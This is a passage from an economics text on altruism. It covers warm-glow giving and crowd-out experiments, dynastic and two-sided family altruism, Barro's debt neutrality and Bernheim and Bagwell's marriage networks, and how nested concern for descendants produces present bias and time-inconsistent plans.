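The same preferences also explain why so many people give. If others give the charity a million dollars, the pure altruist gives nothing. The impure altruist in the middle row still gives $6.67, almost all of it for the warm glow, and crowd-out falls to about 7 percent. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) also shows that, under these preferences, moving income from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises total giving.

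### What a giver who wants only the glow ignores

Warm glow makes the equations of mutual concern much easier to solve. If Ann's overall utility is v_A + w(g), where w(g) is now the glow from her gift, Ben's utility doesn't appear in it. If Ben's utility has the same form, each can be solved without the other, so there is no regress and no limit on how strong the glow can be.

Warm glow avoids the problem of nested altruism only if it replaces concern for the other person's utility. If U_A = v_A + a·U_B + w(g), and Ben's utility has a similar formula, the glow w(g) simply adds to v_A, and the product of the two concern weights must still be below 1.

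Removing the regress this way also means that Ann no longer responds to what her gift achieves. She is indifferent between a charity that turns each dollar into 90 cents' worth of food and one that turns it into 10 cents' worth. A lawyer who wants the glow of helping in person may spend a Saturday sorting tins at a food bank, even though the food bank would much rather have a day of her wages. If Ann and Ben handed each other $20 every morning, both would have as much money as before, but each would count the exchange as an improvement.

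### Evidence from giving

Outside the laboratory, most studies have found that government grants crowd out few private donations, which seems to favour warm glow. Andreoni's 2007 survey gives two reasons for caution. Voters who like a charity may both donate to it and elect officials who fund it, which hides crowd-out. When Abigail Payne corrected for this, her estimate of crowd-out rose from about zero to around 50 percent. Charities also cut fundraising after they receive a grant, so donations may fall because fewer people are asked to give.

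Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, removed the altruistic reason to give. Each participant chose a charity and could donate part of her money to it. The experimenter gave the charity a dollar less for every dollar she donated, so it received the same amount whatever she did. A pure altruist would keep everything. About 57 percent of participants gave something, and the average gift was 20 percent of the money they had.

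This is direct evidence that people give for reasons other than raising the charity's total, but some of those reasons may not be warm glow. Participants may have wanted to save the experimenter money or do what they thought the experimenter expected.

Other experiments measure crowd-out. Gary Bolton and Elena Katok gave some subjects $18 and their recipients $2, and gave others $15 and their recipients $5. Pure altruists would have passed on $3 less in the second case, but the actual drop was only 74 percent of that. Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston found either no crowd-out or complete crowd-out, depending on how they described the tax.

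Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, point out that a single measurement of crowd-out is weak evidence about motives. Suppose a donor has $40, others give $10, and crowd-out is 80 percent. The donor could have α = 0.40 and β = 0.10, or α = β = 0.35. She could also have no altruism at all and give away 80 percent of whatever she has, since a dollar of tax would then lower her gift by 80 cents.

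Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues therefore measured crowd-out at two levels of giving by others. They paired each of 85 students with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum towards books for the child, and the student could add to it. Nobody else was providing books. Each student made six decisions with different amounts of money, and the researchers carried out one, chosen at random.

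In one comparison, the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 while the student's own money fell from $46 to $40. In another, the gift rose from $28 to $34, with the same fall in the student's money. Crowd-out was 97 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second. Only the second figure is statistically distinguishable from complete crowd-out. A researcher who had tested only the lower level would have concluded that the students were pure altruists.

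The impure model predicts the decline in crowd-out. As a child gets more books from others, another book matters less, so the warm glow becomes a larger part of the reason to give. The evidence for the decline is fairly weak (p = 0.07), but it is stronger when the foundation gave more and the student's own money stayed the same (p = 0.013).

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues used all six decisions to estimate that α is 0.594 and β is 0.021 for a representative student. The glow is a small part of these preferences, but it matters most when others give a lot. With these estimates, a student with $40 would give about $23 to a child who had $4 from the foundation, and about $2 to a cause that already had very large sums. The researchers calculated that the glow is the only motive left at the margin once others give more than about $62.

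The students also differed from one another. By the estimates, 37 were pure altruists, 33 had both motives and 8 wanted only the warm glow. The other seven made choices too extreme to classify, mostly by giving everything or nothing every time. So about half of the students showed some warm glow, which is close to the share who gave in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment. The amounts are harder to reconcile, because a gift of $2 out of $40 is 5 percent, while Crumpler and Grossman found average gifts of 20 percent when giving achieved nothing for the charity. Perhaps some of the giving in their experiment was a response to the experimenter.

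The NonProfit Times' *"Glow" Beat Benefit In Fundraising Test* reports a field experiment with Pick.Click.Give, a donation programme in Alaska. Households that received a message about the warm glow of giving were about 5 percent more likely to give than households that read about the benefits to recipients, and their gifts were 20 percent larger. However, people who were moved by the warm-glow message may still have cared about the recipients.

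### Is warm glow only a name?

A sceptic might say that warm glow is just a label for any giving that altruism fails to explain. Andreoni later called it an ad hoc fix, and in the abstract of his 1990 paper he mentions social pressure, guilt and sympathy alongside it. A term that covers all of these motives can fit almost any pattern of gifts.

The sceptic is right about the most general version of the model. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues accept that, without restrictions on preferences, it makes no testable predictions beyond the assumption that crowd-out is incomplete. But under fairly mild restrictions, such as those in the logarithmic formula, it also predicts that crowd-out falls as others give more. Nobody had evidence for this prediction when Andreoni proposed the model, so the experiment could have refuted it.

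That test leaves open what the glow is. It probably includes some desire for recognition, because people give more when experiments reveal who gave and how much. But the students who gave books were anonymous unless they chose to receive an acknowledgement from the Red Cross, so recognition is unlikely to explain all of it. Brain-imaging studies consistently find activity in reward networks when people choose to give. This activity could reflect a glow from the act of giving or pleasure at the thought of a child getting a book.

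We can separate the motives further by changing the situation in which people give. Someone who gives to impress others should give less in private. Someone who gives because it is awkward to refuse should try to avoid being asked, while someone who enjoys giving should welcome the chance. Economists have studied all these cases, and could eventually use the results to replace the single warm-glow term with several more specific ones.

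### Should a planner count the glow?

Peter Diamond's *Optimal Tax Treatment of Private Contributions for Public Goods With and Without Warm Glow Preferences* (2006) raises the question of whether a government should count warm glow as a benefit when deciding how to treat donations. Andreoni's *The Economics of Philanthropy and Fundraising, Volume I* (2013) presents Diamond's paper and Kaplow's note on subsidising gifts as two views of the best subsidy.

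Whether the government counts the glow can change the subsidy a good deal. In the earlier example, Ann has $90 and gives Ben $30. If she doesn't care how he fares and instead gets a glow of 0.5·ln(g) from the amount g he receives, she still gives $30, and the two possible subsidies are also the same as before. The subsidy is 50 cents per dollar Ben receives if the government leaves out the glow, and 67 cents if it counts it.

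When Ann cared about Ben himself, the subsidy was larger because the planner counted his benefit twice. With warm glow, the extra amount is Ann's own feeling, so a planner who wants to leave it out needs a reason other than double counting.

One reason to leave warm glow out of a welfare calculation is that counting it can favour wasteful ways of raising money. Suppose a charity needs $10. The government could tax Ann $10, or the charity could spend $1 on a campaign that persuades her to give $11. If giving would bring her a glow worth $3, a planner who counts the glow prefers the campaign, because Ann's net cost is $8 instead of $10. A planner who leaves it out prefers the tax, which raises the same amount for the charity and takes $1 less from Ann. The planner who counts the glow would also approve of Ann and Ben giving each other $20 every day, because both would enjoy giving and neither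 would lose any money.

Still, if Ann feels happier after giving, it seems odd to ignore this while counting the pleasure she gets from a meal. Her happiness makes her life go better, so it belongs in her private utility, just as the harm grief does to parents belongs in theirs. But the β in the formula describes what she chooses, and people can make the same choice for different reasons, so it may not measure happiness.

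Suppose a collector rings Ann's doorbell. She would pay up to $12 to avoid the guilt of refusing, so she gives him $10. Her neighbour also gives $10, because he gets a warm glow from giving that he values at $12. The visit leaves the neighbour $2 better off and Ann $10 worse off than if the collector had never come. A planner who assumes that both gave for the warm glow would want more collectors, but Ann would prefer fewer. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, mention the discomfort of saying no to a fundraiser and warn against assuming that anything that increases donations is good for society.

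The usual test of tax deductions for donations leaves out the donors' warm glow. A deduction passes if charities gain more than the government loses in revenue. This happens when a 1 percent fall in the cost of giving raises donations by more than 1 percent. Andreoni's 2007 survey reports one careful estimate of 1.26 percent, by Gerald Auten, Holger Sieg and Charles Clotfelter, and another of only 0.51 percent in the long run, by William Randolph. The deduction passes if the first estimate is right but fails if the second is, in which case the argument for it depends more on how much the donors' own gains should count.

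## Parents, children and the endless family

Unlike a parent who gives only for the warm glow, a parent who cares about her child's overall utility ends up caring about her grandchildren too, because the child cares about the next generation in the same way. Economists use such chains of concern to study whether taxes and government debt change what families consume.

### From child to descendants

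Suppose each person has one child and puts a concern weight b on the child's overall utility. For generation t,

U_t = v_t + b·U_(t+1).

Substituting the child's equation into the parent's, then the grandchild's, and so on gives

U_0 = v_0 + b·v_1 + b²·v_2 + b³·v_3 + …

A descendant s generations away therefore has a weight of b^s. At b = 0.5, the four generations from parent to great-grandchild have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The parent would give up one unit of her own private utility for her great-grandchild only if he gained more than 8 units.

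The number of descendants also matters. If everyone has two children and gives each a weight of b, there are 2^s descendants s generations away, and their combined weight is (2b)^s. At b = 0.4, the generations' weights, starting with the parent's own, are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and they add up to 5. At b = 0.5, each generation's combined weight equals the parent's own, so the total grows without limit if the family never dies out.

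### Caring about parents too

Children often care about their parents, which economists call two-sided altruism, the subject of Kimball (1987), in *Making sense of two-sided altruism*. Going back to one child each, let a be the weight on the parent's overall utility:

U_t = v_t + a·U_(t−1) + b·U_(t+1).

Concern can now go round in loops, so the weights need an upper limit. To find it, let p be the effective weight a person puts on her child, divided by the effective weight she puts on herself. As with the three friends, this ratio is the total strength of the routes from her to the child that don't return to her. One is the direct route, b. Every other route goes on to the grandchild, with a strength of p², and then comes back up to the child, with a weight of a. So

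p = b + a·p², which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 4ab)) / (2a).

The square root exists only if ab is at most 1/4. The ratio for her own parent is the same expression with a and b swapped. Both ratios are below 1, so that concern fades with distance in both directions, exactly when

a + b < 1.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, a person values a gain to her child 0.56 times as much as the same gain to herself. This is more than 0.5 because the grandchild also cares about the child. She values a gain to her grandchild about 0.32 times as much as her own, and a gain to her parent 0.23 times as much.

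### When the chain has no end

A longer family has more loops, so the limit on concern is lower. The table shows this limit when people care equally about their parents and their children.

| Generations in the family | Both weights must be below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| Endless | 0.5 |

Finite and endless families also differ when the weights are unequal. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the equations have a sensible solution for any finite number of generations. In an endless family, p is about 1.18, so a person's concern grows with each later generation. She values a gain to a descendant ten generations later about five times as much as an equal gain to herself. If life is equally good for every generation, her overall utility is infinite.

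In a finite family, we could control these weights by measuring each generation's utility in smaller units than the last. In an endless one, the units would shrink towards zero. The infinite version of Bergstrom's dominant-diagonal condition, as Shinotsuka writes it, rules this out by requiring the units to stay within fixed bounds. It also requires that the gap between the two sides of the inequality not shrink to zero.

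That gap matters even when concern runs only from parent to child. Suppose the first generation puts a weight of 1/2 on the second, the second puts 2/3 on the third, the third puts 3/4 on the fourth, and so on. Every weight is below 1, but the first generation's effective weights on itself and each later generation are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without bound.

An endless chain can also have too many solutions. If b = 0.5, no one cares about their parents, and every private utility is 1, the natural solution is an overall utility of 2 for everyone. But utilities of 3, 4, 6, 10, 18, ... for successive generations also satisfy every equation, since 3 = 1 + 0.5·4, 4 = 1 + 0.5·6, and so on. Each generation's utility exceeds 2 only because the next generation's is higher still. In a finite family, the last generation has no children, which fixes its utility and therefore everyone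 else's. In an endless family, we have to assume that utility stays within bounds to rule out the growing solution.

The economist Debraj Ray wrote in 1987 that working out how such equations translate into preferences over consumption looked like "quite a challenge, especially for models with an infinite horizon". Hori and Kanaya took up the two-sided case in 1989. Shinotsuka later proved two results that allow concern to be non-linear and to extend to any generation:

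- A solution exists if each generation's utility never falls when the others' rise, and stays within fixed limits, for any given consumption, however happy or unhappy the others are. There may be more than one solution.
- Exactly one bounded solution exists if, in addition to some continuity and boundedness assumptions, there is a number δ below 1 such that changing everyone else's utility by at most one unit never changes a generation's own by more than δ. With linear two-sided concern, this means a + b < 1.

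### Why government debt might not matter

In 1974, Robert Barro applied the one-sided chain to government debt in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* Suppose a parent has $100 and her child will have $20. Both have logarithmic private utility, her weight on the child is 0.5, and we ignore interest and later generations. She wants the child to consume half as much as she does, so she consumes $80 and leaves $20, which brings the child's total to $40.

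The government now borrows $10 and gives it to the parent, planning to tax the child $10 to repay the loan. The parent has $110 and the child will have $10 after the tax. They still have $120 between them, so the parent still wants to consume $80. She saves the whole $10 and leaves $30, and the debt changes nobody's consumption. Economists call this result Ricardian equivalence. It also holds if the government taxes the great-grandchild instead, as long as every generation in between leaves money to the next and adjusts the amount.

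If the child were going to have $70, the parent would like to take about $13 from him, but she can't leave a negative bequest. She leaves nothing, and if the government gives her $10, she spends it. The child then consumes $60 instead of $70.

Neutrality therefore depends on operative transfers, and *Operative Gift and Bequest Motives* (Abel, 1987) works out when families make them. In this model, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Suppose each person has one child and, without any gifts, a dollar saved in youth would become $2 in old age. People would then save until a dollar was worth twice as much to them in youth as in old age. An old parent would see that a dollar was worth twice as much to her child as to her, so she would leave a bequest if her weight on the child were above 0.5. The child would support her only if his weight on her private utility were above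 2. If neither weight is high enough, neither gives the other money, and government debt affects what each generation consumes.

### Everyone is somebody's in-law

In Barro's model, each family is a single line of descent in which each child has one parent. *Is Everything Neutral?* (Bernheim and Bagwell, 1986) adds marriage to the model, with startling results.

Suppose Ann's son marries Ben's daughter. Ann and Ben each have $100 and care about how much the couple consumes, so each gives the couple $40. The government then takes $10 from Ann and gives it to Ben. Ann gives the couple $10 less and Ben gives $10 more, as two donors to the same charity would, and everyone consumes as much as before.

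Now suppose that Ben also has a son, who is married to Cat's daughter, and that the government takes $10 from Ann and gives it to Cat. Ann gives the first couple $10 less. Ben gives them $10 more and gives the second couple $10 less, and Cat gives the second couple $10 more. Ann and Cat may never have met, but Bernheim and Bagwell argue that nobody needs to understand the whole chain, because people could keep their own consumption steady and adjust their gifts when their circumstances change.

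An income tax has no effect either. If Ann pays $5 in tax for working an extra hour and Ben receives it, he gives the couple $5 more and she can give them $5 less. That offsets the tax, so it doesn't discourage her from working. A price cut is equivalent to taxing the seller and giving the money to the buyer, so prices would hardly matter.

Unlike in Becker's theorem, the outcome here may be inefficient. The young couple is a public good for Ann and Ben, who may each leave too much of the giving to the other. A tax or subsidy between them wouldn't help.

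These chains would connect most of a country. If every couple has two children who both marry, a couple is linked through its grandchildren to ten other couples of its own generation. Treating the links as random, Bernheim and Bagwell estimate that links between parents and children alone would connect over 86 percent of 25 million couples. Links through grandchildren would leave out only about 1,100 couples. The 86 percent figure is probably too high, because their approximation overlooks small separate clusters of families. Allowing for these brings it closer to 80 percent.

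### Using the absurd result

Bernheim and Bagwell argue that the irrelevance of taxes and prices follows from two of Barro's premises: that operative transfers link parents and children, and that people care about what a gift achieves, not about giving it. They don't believe the conclusion. Anyone who rejects it has to give up one of the premises, and then needs a new argument for Ricardian equivalence. Bernheim and Bagwell suspect that most people would rather win $1,000 in a lottery than hear that a sibling had won it. In a family with operative transfers, which child wins should make no difference, because the parents would adjust their transfers to compensate.

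One reply is that the dynastic model is only an approximation, and that debt may be roughly neutral even though taxes aren't. Bernheim and Bagwell answer that anyone who treats the model as a good approximation for one policy and a terrible one for another has to explain why.

A possible explanation is that people understand their own children's finances but not long chains of in-laws. Debt neutrality would still fail in that case. Suppose the government gives every couple $10 today and will tax every couple in the next generation $10. A couple with two married children gains $10, while the children's households lose $20 between them. If the couple ignores the in-laws, it thinks its family has lost $10, and it spends less. It could offset the policy exactly by giving each child $5, but only if both sets of in-laws do the same. Those in-laws face the same problem with their other child's in-laws,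 and so on through the network.

Other economists have questioned how marriage works in the argument. Laitner (1991), in *Modeling Marital Connections among Family Lines*, lets people choose their spouses, which leads similar people to marry each other. All the versions of the model in the paper tend away from neutrality between families. Cigno, Komura and Luporini (2016), in *Self-enforcing family rules, marriage and the (non)neutrality of public intervention*, replace altruism with family rules that require adults to look after their elderly parents, and let spouses bargain over money. Private action then cancels public policy in some cases but not in general.

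Bernheim and Bagwell also show that the network can discourage giving. Suppose gifts to the youngest generation already link a million middle-aged couples. If Ann gives her son $100, he and his wife will give their own children more, the other grandparents will give less, and the money will spread through the network until almost none is left for Ann's descendants, so she keeps it. Ann's generation gives nothing, even though it cares about its children as much as the next generation, which gives a lot.

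This shows that in a large population, not every link can be operative, however much parents love their children. It weakens the prediction that all taxes are irrelevant, but it doesn't support Barro's result for distant generations, which requires every link in the chain to be operative.

### Other reasons to leave money

The premise that people care only about what a gift achieves fails if parents leave money for reasons other than altruism. Bequests may be accidental, because people who don't know how long they will live keep savings in reserve and die before spending them. Parents may also offer an inheritance in exchange for visits or care. Or they may enjoy the act of giving, a motive known as warm glow.

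These motives lead to different responses to government debt. Take the parent who has $100 and leaves $20, and suppose again that the government gives her $10 and will tax her child $10.

| Motive | What determines the bequest | Change in the bequest |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | How much the child will have to live on | Up $10 |
| Joy of giving | How much she enjoys leaving money (here, a fifth of what she has) | Up $2 |
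| Accident | What she hasn't spent when she dies | Up by whatever is left of the $10 |
| Exchange | What it takes to get the child's attention | Up or down |

If a parent gives money in exchange for a child's attention, a policy that gives the parent money and taxes the child later lets the parent buy more attention, but a child who expects the tax may accept less money for it. Bernheim and Bagwell add that a parent who can credibly threaten to cut off a child has more power if she has more to give. The policy can then change how the child behaves, even if the parent gives something both before and after it. A positive bequest is therefore not enough to show that a transfer is operative in the sense Barro needs.

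The best evidence in the surveys comes from gifts between living people. Altonji and colleagues found that parents passed on less than 13 cents in the dollar. At that rate, the parent in the table would pass on less than $1.30 of the $10, which is much closer to the joy-of-giving figure than to the altruistic one.

Joy of giving can't fully explain the gifts, because they also responded to the child's own income, which someone who cared only about the size of her gift would ignore. Accident can't explain them, since the givers were alive and chose to give, but it could explain many bequests. Altonji and Villanueva estimated that bequests respond only slightly to parents' lifetime resources, which could result from accident, joy of giving, or a few altruists among many parents who leave nothing.

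Differences within families would be more informative. Altruistic parents should leave more to a poorer child, whereas parents whose bequests are accidental have no reason to. If parents exchange bequests for attention, a child should be more attentive to a parent who has wealth and could still leave it to someone else. And if bequests are accidental, parents who can buy a guaranteed income for life should leave less, because they need to keep less in reserve.

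## Why generations that care about each other disagree about plans

In Barro's chain of parents and children, a grandmother cares about her grandchildren only because her child does. Many grandmothers would say they also love their grandchildren directly. If a grandmother cares about her grandchildren directly as well as about her child's overall utility, she will want her child to save more for the grandchildren than the child wants to.

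Suppose Ann has a son, Max, and he has a daughter, Lily. Lily cares only about herself. Max puts a concern weight of 0.3 on Lily's utility, while Ann puts 0.3 on Max's overall utility and 0.18 on Lily's. Then

U_Max = v_Max + 0.3·v_Lily

U_Ann = v_Ann + 0.3·U_Max + 0.18·v_Lily = v_Ann + 0.3·v_Max + 0.27·v_Lily.

Ann values a gain to Lily 0.9 times as much as the same gain to Max, but Max values it only 0.3 times as much as the same gain to himself. If Max has $100 to divide between himself and Lily, and private utilities are logarithmic, he leaves Lily about $23, but Ann would like him to leave about $47.

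Without the direct weight of 0.18, Ann's effective weights on Max and Lily would be 0.3 and 0.09. She would then want Max to leave $23 too. Max's money would matter to her only through his overall utility, so the division he likes best would also be best for her.

Ann and Max are equally generous. Ann values a gain to Max 0.3 times as much as a gain to herself, and Max gives Lily's gains the same weight relative to his own. They disagree because Lily is one generation away from Max and two away from Ann.

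### Plans that people don't keep

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but the later decision-maker wants to change it without having learned anything new. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied this problem for one person who spreads his spending over time. He might value champagne on 26 September more because it is his birthday, or because the date is close. The birthday causes no conflict because it is just as special from any distance, but the date's closeness changes as time passes. Strotz showed that if the weight a person gives a date depends on how close it is, he will keep to his plans only if each extra year of delay reduces that weight by the same proportion.

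Strotz compared this person to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the oldest dies and the next brother takes over, with his own view of how to divide the money.

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak studied this problem across generations in their 1968 paper, *On Second-Best National Savings and Game-Equilibrium Growth*. In their model, each generation gives its own private utility a weight of 1 and gives later generations weights of B·D, B·D², B·D³ and so on. D reduces the weight with each further generation, while B applies equally to all later generations. There is no conflict if B is 1, but if B is below 1, each generation favours itself over all later ones, which economists call present bias. David Laibson later used the same weights to describe one person's saving.

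### How nested concern produces present bias

Phelps and Pollak's weights apply to private utilities, but they can result from concern for overall utilities. Suppose each generation puts a concern weight of k·r^s on the overall utility of the generation s steps ahead:

U_0 = v_0 + k·r·U_1 + k·r²·U_2 + k·r³·U_3 + …

The solution takes four steps.

1. Write the same equation for generation 1 and multiply it by r:

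   r·U_1 = r·v_1 + k·r²·U_2 + k·r³·U_3 + …

2. Subtract this from the equation for U_0. Everything from U_2 onwards cancels, which leaves

   U_0 = v_0 − r·v_1 + r(1 + k)·U_1.

3. Let D = r(1 + k). Replace U_1 using the same formula, then U_2, and so on:

   U_0 = v_0 + (D − r)·v_1 + D(D − r)·v_2 + D²(D − r)·v_3 + …

4. Since D − r = k·r, we can write it as B·D, where B = k/(1 + k). So

   U_0 = v_0 + B·D·v_1 + B·D²·v_2 + B·D³·v_3 + …

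This solution requires D to be below 1, which is the same as requiring each generation's concern weights to add up to less than 1.

With r = 0.6 and k = 0.5, the concern weights are 0.3, 0.18, 0.108 and so on. D is 0.9 and B is 1/3, which gives these effective weights:

| Who is deciding | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.243 |
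| Generation 1 | – | 1 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Generation 2 | – | – | 1 | 0.3 |

Ann (generation 0) gives Lily (generation 2) 0.9 times the weight she gives Max (generation 1), but Max gives Lily only 0.3 times the weight he gives himself. Of Ann's 0.27 weight on Lily, 0.18 comes from direct concern and 0.09 comes through her concern for Max.

Since k/(1 + k) is always below 1, any amount of direct concern of this kind produces present bias. The conflict shrinks as concern for later generations falls relative to concern for the next one. For example, with k = 9 and r = 0.09, the first two concern weights are 0.81 and about 0.07. D is still 0.9, but B is also 0.9, so generation 1 values generation 2 0.81 times as much as itself.

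### Which weights can come from altruism

In *Discounting and altruism to future decision-makers*, Saez-Marti and Weibull (2005) started with weights on private utilities and asked whether concern for later decision-makers' overall utilities could have produced those weights. They found that it could produce many of the patterns of weights that economists use, but not all.

Their working paper, *Discounting and Future Selves* (2002), gives a method for finding the concern weights. The concern weight on a generation is the effective weight minus the part that comes through the generations in between. For a grandchild, that part is the square of the effective weight on the child, so in Ann's case the concern weight is 0.27 − 0.3² = 0.18.

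A concern weight can be negative. Suppose each parent gives her child's private utility a weight of 0.8 and gives later generations nothing. Her concern weight on her grandchild must then be −0.64, to cancel the concern that comes through her child, as when Ann cared about Ben but not about his friend Cat.

Saez-Marti and Weibull prove that no ill will is needed if the ratio of each generation's effective weight to the previous generation's never falls. Ann's ratios are 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and so on, so her weights meet this condition. If the ratio is constant, only the next generation has a nonzero concern weight.

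Some altruistic patterns fail this test. Suppose everyone puts 0.6 on their child's overall utility, 0.36 on their grandchild's and nothing on later generations. The effective weights are 0.6 on the child, 0.72 on the grandchild and 0.648 on the great-grandchild. The proportion between successive weights rises to 1.2 and then falls to 0.9. A grandmother with these weights would rather help her grandchild than her child, although her direct concern for the grandchild is smaller.

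The same method works for one person's future selves. Saez-Marti and Weibull cite an estimate of B = 0.55 and D = 0.96 per year from American data, which corresponds to k = 1.22 and r = 0.43. They warn that such estimates probably depend on the length of the period, so we can infer little about generations from this one.

### What the conflict depends on

The conflict doesn't depend on the formula k·r^s. *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) starts with one generation's ranking of consumption streams, which are lists of what it and every later generation would consume. The paper assumes that this generation uses its own preferences to judge how well off its descendants would be.

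Their main axiom is pure altruism. If two streams give Ann the same consumption, and she thinks every later generation would be indifferent between them, then she is indifferent too. Together with some standard axioms, this is equivalent to her overall utility being a function of her own consumption and her descendants' overall utilities. If that function rises with every descendant's utility, she has present bias. If all generations share these preferences, their plans conflict. For this conflict to arise, each generation need only care about the next one and at least one other.

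To get a more specific formula, Galperti and Strulovici add a monotonicity axiom and two others:

- **Separability.** How Ann weighs Max's overall utility against Lily's doesn't depend on how anyone else fares.
- **Altruism stationarity.** Suppose Ann's consumption and Max's overall utility are the same under two plans, and she prefers one of them for the sake of Lily and later generations. If Max dropped out of the family line and everyone after him moved one step closer to Ann, she would still prefer what that plan gives them.

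They prove that her overall utility then has the form

U_0 = v_0 + r·G(U_1) + r²·G(U_2) + r³·G(U_3) + …,

where G rises with a descendant's utility. If G is a straight line with slope k, this is the earlier formula, and Phelps and Pollak's weights follow. If G flattens out as people do better, the weights depend on how everyone fares. Ann would then make larger sacrifices for her descendants if she learned that they would be poorer than she had expected.

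Phelps and Pollak called the case with B = 1 perfect altruism. Galperti and Strulovici think the present-biased weights reflect a deeper altruism, because they include direct concern for every generation. Which description fits depends on what we hold fixed. Ann's weights of 0.3 and 0.27 are less generous than the 0.9 and 0.81 she would have if B were 1 and D were the same. But they are more generous than the 0.3 and 0.09 she would have if she cared just as much about Max but had no direct concern for Lily.

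Direct concern leads to conflict only when Ann adds it to the concern that comes through Max. She could instead care directly about everyone's private utility, with weights of 0.3 for Max and 0.09 for Lily, and ignore Max's love for Lily. She would then make the same choices as if she cared only about Max's overall utility, so she and Max would agree. With weights of 0.3 and 0.27, she counts Lily's benefit twice, once through Max and once directly. She may want to do this, but it is why she and Max disagree.

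### When descendants have different preferences

Dziewulski and Woźny call this approach ego-centric, because the decision-maker projects her own preferences onto others. They think it is suitable when she doesn't know what the others want. She may not know what people born in 200 years will want, but Ann probably knows what Max wants.

Millner (2016) finds that the usual derivations of both constant and present-biased discounting are not robust when people's preferences differ. To see why, suppose each parent cares only about their child's overall utility. Half of parents put a weight of 0.9 on it and half put 0.3, and nobody knows in advance which kind of parent a child will be. The average weight is 0.6, so the expected weights on the next three generations are:

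| Parent's own weight | Child | Grandchild | Great-grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.324 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.108 |

Neither parent discounts at a constant rate from the start, and the weights in the second row look like present bias. Yet neither parent would overrule the child, because each wants whatever raises the child's overall utility. Generations can therefore have present-biased weights without being in conflict.

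### Putting the money in a trust

Suppose Ann has $157 and Max and Lily have nothing. With logarithmic private utility, her favourite plan is $100 for herself, $30 for Max and $27 for Lily. If she leaves Max $57, he will keep about $44 and leave Lily $13. A trust that pays Max $30 and holds the other $27 for Lily would carry out Ann's plan, and she would give up almost $8 to have one.

Strotz called this strategy precommitment, and gave the example of people who use savings plans with poor returns because the plans force them to save. He thought people would commit themselves more often if they were certain about their future tastes and opportunities. The same uncertainty affects trusts, since a strict trust would still pay Max $30 if he fell ill and needed $40.

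The trust enforces Ann's plan and lowers Max's overall utility. Strotz asked at which date a person's wishes should be sovereign, especially if the maker of an irrevocable trust later tries to revoke it. He thought consumer sovereignty had no meaning here, because a person over time is like many different people. His practical suggestion was to let people make binding choices only for dates at least a couple of years ahead. Writing in the 1950s, he trusted Mr Smith to choose between the Mr Smith of 1960 and the Mr Smith of 1970, but worried more about choices that involved immediate satisfaction.

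In a family, this reasoning seems to favour Ann, since she is choosing between two other people while Max is choosing between himself and Lily. But it treats Max's preference for himself as a temptation. He might reply that a man is entitled to care more about his own life than his mother does.

### Letting each generation choose

If Ann can't set up a trust, she can at least take Max's choice into account. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those that people will follow. With logarithmic utility, Ann still leaves $57. With other utility functions, she might leave more to make up for the small share that reaches Lily, or less because Max keeps so much of it.

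In Phelps and Pollak's version, each generation can choose only its own saving. Suppose it inherits the nation's capital, consumes part of it and passes on the rest with interest. With logarithmic utility and the weights B = 1/3 and D = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| | Share generation 0 consumes | Share each later generation consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 0's favourite plan | 25% | 10% |
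| Each generation chooses for itself | 25% | 25% |
| The best rule that is the same for everyone | 12% | 12% |

Every generation prefers the common rule to each choosing for itself. Generation 0 would cut its consumption by half if it could be sure its descendants would do the same, but it can't make them do so. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* suggests that trade between people who live at different times may be impossible.

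Each generation controls only its own saving, so its plans for later generations don't bind them. This arrangement respects the choices of whoever is alive, but it can leave every generation worse off by its own standards. The conflict doesn't involve the Samaritan's dilemma, because nobody is saving too little in the hope of being rescued.

### If Max also cares about Ann

Ann's wishes might influence Max without a trust if he cares about her. Let a be his concern weight on her overall utility:

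U_Max = v_Max + 0.3·v_Lily + a·U_Ann.

Solving this together with Ann's equation, we find that Max values a gain to Lily 0.3 + 0.18a times as much as the same gain to himself. At a = 0.5, this is 0.39, and he leaves Lily $28 of his $100 instead of $23. At a = 1, he leaves her $32, but Ann still wants Lily to get $47. Backward-looking concern narrows the disagreement but can't remove it, because Max and Ann would agree only at a = 10/3, where the product of their weights on each other is 1 and the equations have no unique solution.

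Here Max makes the decision, and Ann's plan counts to the extent that he cares about her. It could still count after her death, because overall utility describes what she wanted, not what she feels.

Concern for parents can also reverse the bias. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017), in *Future-biased intergenerational altruism*, study people whose lives overlap and who care about both their parents and their children. These people are more patient about the near future than about the distant future. As a result, today's government, which represents the people now alive, disagrees with later governments. Gonzalez and colleagues show that such governments can have a reason to create and maintain a pay-as-you-go pension system, in which workers pay for current retirees.

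### Policies that last for generations

Present bias can stop a society from carrying out a policy that every generation supports in principle. Suppose building a sea wall lowers the builders' private utility by 1 unit and raises the next generation's by 2. With the weights in the first table, generation 0 loses 0.4 if it builds the wall, since −1 + 0.3·2 = −0.4. But it gains 0.24 if generation 1 builds one for generation 2, since −0.3 + 0.27·2 = 0.24. Generation 1 later faces the same loss of 0.4 and would also rather leave the job to its children. A law that ordered generation 1 to build the wall would work only if generation 1 couldn't repeal it.

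The bias also makes it hard to infer a discount rate for long-lived policies from people's savings. Generation 0's sacrifices for its children imply a discount factor of 0.3. A government that applied this factor four times would give the fourth generation from now a weight of 0.0081. Generation 0 gives it a weight of 0.3·0.9³, or about 0.22, which is 27 times as much.

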